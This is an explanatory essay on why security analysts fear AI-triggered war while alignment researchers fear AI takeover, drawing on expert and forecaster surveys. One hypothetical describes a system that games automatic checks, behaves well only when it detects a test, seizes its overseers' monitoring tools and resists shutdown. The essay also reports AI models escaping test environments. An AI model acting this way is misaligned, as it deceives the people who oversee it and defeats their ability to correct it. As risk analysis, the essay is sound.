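# Why security analysts and alignment researchers rank AI-triggered war differently from AI takeover

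## The two dangers and the two communities

Security analysts and alignment researchers both study how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. Security analysts, who study or work in international relations, defence and nuclear policy, tend to worry mostly about war between states. Alignment researchers, who work on making advanced AI safe and controllable, tend to worry mostly about AI systems that escape human control and take power.

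A security analyst might fear a crisis in which AI leaves a president only a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or one in which a government learns that a rival can now find its missile submarines. An alignment researcher might fear that an AI company will hand most of its work to systems that outmanoeuvre its staff, who notice too late to correct the systems or switch them off.

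### AI-triggered war

An AI-triggered war is a war between states that would not have happened, or would not have become catastrophic, without developments in AI. Humans wage it, but AI changes what each side fears or how long its leaders have to think.

Many of the scenarios involve nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker too great. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A government that is sure its weapons would survive can wait in a crisis, but one that expects to lose them within hours has a reason to fire early. If it expects to lose them some years later, it has a reason to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Escalation is the growth of a limited clash into a larger or more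 violent one, sometimes against the wishes of both sides.

Submarines are the usual example because they carry the nuclear weapons that are hardest to find. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) supposed that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. On that assumption, they estimated that before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first went on patrol, undersea science would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. They offered this as an illustration and did not predict dates.

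A separate worry is that using AI to speed up decisions would leave less time for diplomacy in a crisis. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI policy worlds. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

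Suppose two nuclear powers confront each other over a blockade. One side's intelligence service reports that the other side's AI-run sensors have begun tracking the first side's submarines. The report may be wrong, but the leaders have only an hour to weigh it, and they decide to launch their missiles before the other side can destroy them. Every AI system in this scenario works as its operators intended.

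### AI takeover

The second danger comes from AI that does not work as its makers intended, usually AI more capable than the kind that tracks submarines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them. Specialists dispute how useful the term "superintelligence" is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon called the usual wording "more of a placeholder than a definition".

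Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explained why alignment is hard. Developers train many systems by rewarding results that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training is only weak evidence of alignment, since many different goals could produce it, and a system might act quite differently once deployed.

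In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. Suppose a company trains a system to run its software research and rewards it for work that passes automatic checks. The system comes to pursue something close to passing the checks, which differs from what the company wanted. It behaves well whenever it detects a test. Over several months, thousands of copies gain access to the company's servers, its money and the tools that staff use to monitor them, and some copies spread to machines elsewhere. The staff then try to shut the systems down and fail, and at no point has one government attacked another.

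Policy documents more often use the broader phrase "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes cases where people passively hand over control and cases where systems actively undermine control measures. Takeover is at the severe end of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It notes that some experts find these cases implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention.

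Fear of AI takeover could lead to an AI-triggered war. A state might bomb a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence. This would be an AI-triggered war rather than a takeover because humans would wage it.

### Security analysts

Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined the field as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". It is fairly young as an academic subject. Before the Second World War, mainly professional soldiers and military historians took an interest in strategy, but nuclear weapons drew in civilians. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote of the American military establishment that "its chief purpose must be to avert" wars. Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, quoted this line as a founding statement of the belief that the bomb had changed the nature of warfare.

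Walt dated the field's "Golden Age" to the years from 1955 to 1965. Its central question was how states could use weapons of mass destruction as instruments of policy when any use risked a nuclear exchange. Much of the important work took place at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Defense Department. The analysts came from many disciplines, including economics (Thomas Schelling), physics (Herman Kahn) and mathematics (Albert Wohlstetter). A study of how vulnerable American bomber bases were to attack gave rise to the theory of nuclear stability, which centres on second-strike capability. Apart from the bombing of Japan, these analysts had no nuclear war to study, so they relied heavily on deduction and game theory.

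Their successors work in political science departments, think tanks, defence ministries and the armed forces. They read journals such as *International Security* and *Survival*, along with the Cold War classics on deterrence, and some of them work with classified information. The field long ago expanded to include conventional warfare and the domestic causes of conflict, but its subject is still war between states. Rendall and colleagues observed that when international relations scholars turned to AI, they concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. A scholar who studies how image recognition might help find missile launchers has no particular reason to think about takeover.

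### Alignment researchers

The worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal is older than the alignment community, and one early statement of it used nuclear war as the example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. He argued that programmers would have to train such a machine on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener also saw that a machine can work faster than people can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

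Wiener's example contains both dangers, but the communities that now study them developed separately. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes everything else to do it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set up an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. These people came together over the problem of how to keep a system more capable than its makers working towards what its makers want.

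Alignment researchers now work mostly at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. They post papers to preprint servers without waiting for journal review, and argue about them on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Many consider journals too slow for a field where results can be out of date within months. Until recently most academics treated them as a fringe group, but that has changed quickly. Applications to one training programme for new alignment researchers rose about twentyfold in three years.

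*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a scholarly study of these networks, describes them as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It traces the community's core ideas to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to the study of existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Newcomers to alignment therefore encounter the possibility of takeover from the start, and it is often their reason for joining.

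At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, several speakers described a "translation problem" between policymakers and AI developers. Policymakers often lacked a detailed understanding of what current models can do, and developers often knew too little about nuclear operations and crisis decisions to anticipate how their systems would behave in those settings.

### Exceptions on both sides

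Security analysts tend to fear war and alignment researchers tend to fear takeover, though there are prominent exceptions. No single survey appears to have asked both groups to make the same comparison, so the evidence for this tendency comes from separate polls and from what members of each group choose to study and write about.

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, is one exception. Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI could produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power, help non-experts build dangerous weapons, become an independent actor on the world stage, or set off an unstable race between nations. He urged the government to plan for a loss of control as it would for other contingencies. RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of senior US national security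 officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies indicators and warnings, a method intelligence agencies use to spot a coming attack, to AI systems that slip out of control.

Fearon considered the same five problems and reached a different view. In the essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubted that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, and expected the most worrying effects to come from individuals and small groups with access to weapons of mass destruction or tools of mass subversion. Fearon reported having no "considered views" on AI as an independent actor, which is different from calling takeover unlikely. The apparent gap between the communities may exist partly because some security analysts have never ranked takeover at all.

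People on the AI side also write about international security. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, warned in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme with a national security readership. In the OpenAI paper on submarines, Pruet and colleagues acknowledged that the large AI companies had given much of their attention to alignment and safety, and set out to consider relations between states instead.

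Funding explains some of this exchange between the communities. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a leading funder of alignment research and is also among the donors to the RAND initiative that co-commissioned the essays by Fearon and Brundage. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, funders concerned about AI takeover have helped decide which security analysts write about AGI and which questions they answer, so the published work may make the two communities look closer than they are.

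The exceptions also show that a person's training and employer don't determine their ranking. Mitre and Fearon worked from the same list of problems but gave different weight to the possibility that AI becomes an actor in its own right. To adopt the other side's ranking, a security analyst might need convincing evidence that AI systems could act against their operators on a large scale and resist correction. An alignment researcher might need to conclude that developers can keep very capable systems under control, or that states are likely to fight over such systems before anyone has built them.

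## What the surveys show about each group's ranking

In surveys, alignment researchers have said that AI takeover is much more likely than war to lead to existential catastrophe. Security specialists' ranking is less clear, because most surveys of them cover either nuclear war or AI, and those that touch on both do not ask respondents to compare AI-triggered war with AI takeover.

### Researchers in AI safety and governance

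In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Many of the recipients worked at organisations that study alignment or existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey also went to staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that works on national security.

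Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally teaches several AI systems to seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its influence over the future.
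- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Humans fight a war that would not have caused an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median estimate for war was between 10% and 12.5%. The medians for the other four scenarios fell in the same range, and a catch-all option had a median of 20%. By these figures, the researchers thought war about as likely a cause as a single hostile system. Clarke and colleagues also added up each respondent's estimates for the three scenarios in which AI has the wrong goals. The median total was 50%, at least four times the median for war.

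Both results are correct. The survey divided misalignment into three scenarios but left war as one, so each misalignment scenario got only part of the misalignment total. The medians for the three scenarios also need not add up to the median for misalignment as a whole. Suppose three researchers each think there is a 50% chance that misalignment was the cause. The first puts 40% on the single dominant system and 5% on each of the other two misalignment scenarios. The second puts the 40% on the influence-seeking systems, and the third puts it on the easy-to-measure goals. The median for each scenario is then 5%, although all three researchers gave misalignment 50% in total. Something similar happened in the survey, where three medians of 12.5% would add up to only 37.5%.

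The total is the better figure for comparing takeover with war, though it slightly overstates takeover because it includes the scenario of easy-to-measure goals. In that scenario, people lose only some of their influence, which is milder than what most people mean by a takeover.

Respondents disagreed a good deal. For every scenario, including war, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant complete uncertainty. About 69% had lowered the probability they gave to a single dominant system since their first year in the field, perhaps because they now thought something else would happen first.

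The survey also counted only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. A nuclear war that killed several hundred million people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but security analysts worry about wars of that kind and much smaller ones. A researcher could therefore give war 10% in this survey and still think a terrible war is more likely than a takeover.

Respondents also did not say how likely an AI catastrophe was. In a separate 2021 poll of 44 people working on long-term risk from AI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

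By February 2026 some leaders in this community wanted more work on what people might do with AI. That month the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

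The organisers did not ask respondents to divide this probability by cause, so the 25% could include wars as well as takeovers. One respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another could not see how humans would keep control of something far more intelligent than themselves.

Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of the 59, 43 (73%) wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by building a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI takeover, and those who expected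 AGI later leaned towards less.

AI-enabled human takeover differs from AI-triggered war, since a government could use AI to entrench itself without fighting anyone. But the danger comes from human ambitions, which is closer to how security analysts usually think. Relations between China and the United States were also among the areas respondents most wanted to expand. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, with 15% choosing it.

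The scores for effort do not rank the dangers themselves, since someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger may also think that enough people already work on it. One critic pointed out that the scores are also ambiguous because some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget while others asked for more effort on everything.

The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, then given them influential memos that favoured work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers replied that attendees themselves had voted such memos up, and that many had probably answered before reading them. Another reader named five camps with distinct views on existential risk, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. One attendee thought about half of those camps were decently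 represented.

The poll is reasonable evidence that a well-connected part of the community now wants to spread its efforts more widely, but weaker evidence about alignment researchers in general. People who think the risk is small rarely take up this work, so the 25% figure would probably have been lower if the organisers had polled AI researchers at large.

### The forecasting tournament

Comparing the two communities properly would require asking both the same questions. The nearest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

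Each participant forecast a long list of outcomes, then joined a team to debate them, and could revise the forecasts during the discussion. Teams wrote up their main arguments, and there were prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. The idea is that predicting the answers of other careful forecasters requires thinking hard and honestly about the question.

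The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall of the human population below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 as they stood at the end of the tournament. It includes the nuclear and AI experts' forecasts only for their own subjects.

| Forecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
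|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | – | – |
| AI experts | – | – | 12% | 3% |
| General experts on existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% | – | – |
| Experts in fields other than these and nuclear risk | 8% | 0.19% | – | – |

The superforecasters are the only group in the table with a figure in every column. They thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI extinction about five times as likely as nuclear extinction, so their ranking depends on whether the harm is catastrophe or extinction.

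AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and 13 nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. Because the two estimates came from different groups, they don't show that experts rank AI catastrophe above nuclear catastrophe.

In the last row, experts who specialised in neither nuclear weapons nor existential risk in general also gave a nuclear catastrophe an 8% chance. This group presumably included most of the AI experts. So the nuclear specialists were no more worried about their own subject than these other experts were, at least at this level of harm. If the AI experts were typical of the group, they thought an AI catastrophe was about 1.5 times as likely as a nuclear one.

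The nuclear experts' views on AI matter more here, but the evidence is unclear. An independent analysis of the tournament's raw data gives 3% as their median estimate for extinction by 2100. The figure is labeled as an estimate for AI but is then compared with the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons. It is probably the nuclear experts' forecast for AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute's own median for their forecast of nuclear extinction is 0.55%. If so, they thought AI was more than five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and they agreed with the AI experts about the size of the danger from AI.

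That would be a striking result, but it would come from about 14 people who had volunteered for a months-long exercise on existential risk, and they are unlikely to be typical of people who work on deterrence in universities or defence ministries. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The nuclear question also covered much more than AI-triggered war, since it counted deaths from any hostile use of nuclear weapons, including use by terrorists and wars in which AI played no part. Participants talked mostly about Russia's war in Ukraine, tension between China and the United States, past false alarms and the uncertain effects of nuclear winter. Only an unknown part of the 8% is for wars that AI would cause, so some people who ranked nuclear catastrophe first might rank AI takeover above AI-triggered war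 if asked.

The medians also look more precise than they are. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, warns that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate test, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but below one in ten million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. If the way a question is asked can change answers that much, a gap between 8% and 12% means little.

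Specialists may be less suggestible than the public, but the organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Some participants also complained that teammates put in little effort. One recalled a teammate who rated an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

In Karger's interview, the median estimate for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the gap was widest on long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's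 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Participants also said how they would divide money and researchers among efforts to prevent catastrophes. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes, experts still put AI first, but in the closing survey superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The superforecasters apparently thought nuclear weapons deserved more money overall, but that governments and donors were neglecting AI. The 2026 summit produced the opposite pattern, with people who worry a great deal about AI wanting slightly less new work on misaligned takeover.

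All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. More recent figures come from a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who answer forecasting questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

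The experts gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe by the same expert's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The median share of risk attributed to AI was about 30% in the slow scenario and about 67% in the fast one.

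Here the same people compared AI with all other dangers. But they are experts on AI, and a war that AI helps to start could count as either an AI danger or a non-AI one. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right.

### Nuclear and national security specialists

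The largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), treated AI as a secondary concern. Its 110 experts and 41 superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires. The median expert gave a 5% probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster gave 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%.

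The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. Experts who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technology, along with wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control.

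When Williams and colleagues asked nuclear experts what would happen if missile submarines became more detectable, as some fear AI will make them, the median participant's forecast did not change. This suggests that most of the experts did not see better detection alone as a major cause of nuclear war. It does not prove the fear wrong, because a submarine that is somewhat easier to find may still survive, and participants might have answered differently about a fleet that an enemy could destroy in one attack.

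*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed national security practitioners directly about AI, and they gave a surprisingly high probability to loss of control. Of the 350 people invited between April and July 2026, 111 completed the survey. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included retired generals and former senior White House and Defense Department officials.

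The security practitioners surveyed chose their top three threats from AI to US national security. About 72% chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% chose automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third place, with 39% each. The second of these is a slow form of loss of control.

The median respondent also gave a 33% probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Taken alone, the 33% looks higher than the 25% that the leaders at the 2026 summit gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment over a much longer period.

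The practitioners expected far less harm, though. Most put the probability of extinction caused by AI within the next 50 years below 1%. Twenty-six percent gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and most of the rest gave lower figures.

These answers are consistent if "outside human control" covers episodes well short of a takeover. An AI system might escape its operators, break into another company's servers and do some damage before anyone stops it. Several AI models did break out of their test environments and act on real systems in incidents that came to light in July and August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the survey closed on 15 July, just before the first of these incidents became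 public. Respondents might have put loss of control even higher in August.

Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% expected it to reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. Asked how AI would change conflict overall, the largest group (32%) did not know, 23% expected new conflict between great powers, and 19% expected more frequent regional wars. Their top-ranked concern about bringing AI into the armed forces was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage.

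The 54% is the share of people who expected a risk to rise by any amount, while the 33% is a median probability that something will happen. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that practitioners thought war was the greater danger.

A subset of 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, also answered questions about nuclear forces. Of these, 76% expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. Most put two dangers in their top three: mistaken or ambiguous warnings from AI, and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) when time is short. In written comments they worried mainly about accidental nuclear use, such as a false alarm in a crisis that hurries a leader into launching. In all these cases people still make the decision, but they are misled by AI that has no aims of its own.

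Practitioners and alignment leaders had similar views on how soon very capable AI would arrive. The median practitioner expected AGI in 2032, and the median leader at the summit gave it an even chance of existing by 2033. The practitioners took AGI to mean human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, while the summit leaders took it to mean AI able to automate over 90% of jobs. Even with this difference, distant timelines do not explain why the practitioners rated extinction as unlikely.

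Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited the practitioners through professional networks and suggestions from other respondents, so the sample is not a cross-section of the security field. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 35% for defence, weapons and command. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. A deterrence scholar who rarely thinks about AI would probably give lower figures for loss of control, and might give none.

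A survey asking both groups to compare the two risks could start from the questions Clarke and colleagues used in 2020, which covered both war and misalignment. It would also need to include people who study deterrence and ask about wars that humanity survives. There is direct evidence of how AI researchers rank the risks, but until someone runs such a survey, security analysts' ranking has to be inferred from what they say about nuclear war, China and machines that mislead commanders.

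## How the harm, the period and the cause change the order

Two people can agree on how likely every war and every AI failure is and still rank the dangers differently if they disagree about how bad an event must be to count, how far ahead to look, or when to blame AI for a war.

### How much harm counts

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 but less likely to cause extinction. The order reverses because their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives about a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with about 18% for an AI catastrophe. The specialists' medians give about 7% for nuclear weapons and 25% for AI. These figures are rough, because dividing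 one median by another is not the same as asking each forecaster for the ratio.

Participants had reasons to think that some people would survive a nuclear war. The great powers would aim mostly at the Northern Hemisphere, and few governments would bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could reach those places too, but forecasters disagreed about how severe it would be. That disagreement probably helps explain why the estimates of nuclear experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but seven for extinction.

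Some participants made the same point about AI, arguing that it would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote areas, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. Others replied that an AI might not need to hunt anyone down, because using up the resources people depend on, or cooling the planet to suit itself, would kill remote islanders along with everyone else. A war also tends to stop when the combatants run out of weapons or reasons to fight, but a hostile AI that survived its first attack could carry on.

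The reversal may be weaker among the forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers. The top fifth of superforecasters on that measure, 16 people, put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear extinction. Hadshar cautions that this skill may partly reflect familiarity, because superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

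Lower thresholds for harm include different dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe on the tournament's scale by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. For the smaller events, forecasters thought mostly of AI errors in critical infrastructure and of cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, none of which requires a power-seeking AI.

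MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, but they were using a much narrower definition of catastrophe. Their tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the MIT survey counted any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, along with some harms that can't be quantified, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

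The tournament's definitions, which are based on deaths, would also miss a takeover in which most people survive. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader category, existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control even if nobody dies. In 2020 he put its probability within about a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts give a ratio of about 5 to 1. Ord's broader definition could explain some of that difference.

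The same ambiguity affects "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of an AI disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. A shared definition would not reconcile those two, but it might reconcile people whose estimates are closer together.

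Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, tried to estimate how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt guessed that about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of extinction was about 25%. The estimate combines three ways of dying:

- AI systems might expand industry until the planet became uninhabitable. Greenblatt gave this a 15% chance of causing extinction.
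- They might kill people in order to win power or keep it (5%).
- They might want people dead, or changed beyond recognition, for reasons that came out of their training (4%).

If humanity survived all of these, Greenblatt still expected about 35% of people to die, which brings the total to roughly half.

Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably take AI systems less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough. This is why the figure is not higher. Greenblatt put the chance that such a preference would exist and be enough at about 70%. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely, and another writer arrived at 89% expected deaths. Greenblatt called the notes speculative and quickly written. They can't settle the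 number, but they give reasons why a takeover might not lead to extinction.

The gap between the two dangers can almost disappear, depending on which harm is counted. In 2023 one prominent alignment researcher put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 11%. The researcher gave 9% to most people dying around that time for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. On these numbers, someone who counts lost control as the harm would rank takeover as clearly the greater danger, while someone who counts deaths would see little difference.

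In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff found a similar split using reference classes, groups of past events comparable enough to serve as a starting point for a forecast. Averaged across several classes, the probability was about 16% to 26% that AI would come to control human resources and about 0.03% to 4% that it would cause extinction. The ranges are wide because nothing in the past closely resembles superhuman AI.

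Past wars suggest that war is very unlikely to end humanity. *Can a war cause human extinction?* compares war deaths with the world's population. Combatant deaths in the First World War came to about 0.5% of that population, and births more than made up for the losses in the worst years. However, almost all past wars were fought without nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about a war that used thousands of them.

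### The weight of future generations

Some people rank permanent harms first because so many people might live in the future. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex points out that the sun will last another five billion years and that the galaxy could support quintillions of people. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, but a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors rebuilt.

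Even a little concern for future people reverses the superforecasters' order. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 20% of humanity on average, their median forecasts for 2100 imply that nuclear weapons would kill an expected 0.86% of the people alive and AI would kill 0.73%. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and AI moves ahead once those people together count for as much as about 40% of the present population. If the average catastrophe kills 30%, they have to count for slightly more than the whole present population. Both thresholds are tiny compared with quintillions of future people.

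Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think people who never exist lose nothing, so only the deaths matter. Others accept that future people count, but doubt that anyone can predict effects over thousands of years, or don't think a small probability of a vast loss should outweigh likely harms to people alive now.

Another objection is that the future is large only if humanity also survives all the later dangers. If every century brought a 20% chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries. Someone who believes AI is very dangerous can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger will pass, for example because developers will eventually solve alignment for good, but that claim needs its own support.

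Concern for the future also doesn't always justify ranking takeover above war. A war could lead to a worldwide dictatorship or a permanent collapse, and a future without human control might still have value. One respondent to the poll at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but did not assume it would make the future bad.

### How far ahead to look

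The tournament's participants made forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and how the dangers rank depends on the date. The table shows median forecasts. It includes forecasts from AI experts and nuclear experts only on their own subjects.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
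| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

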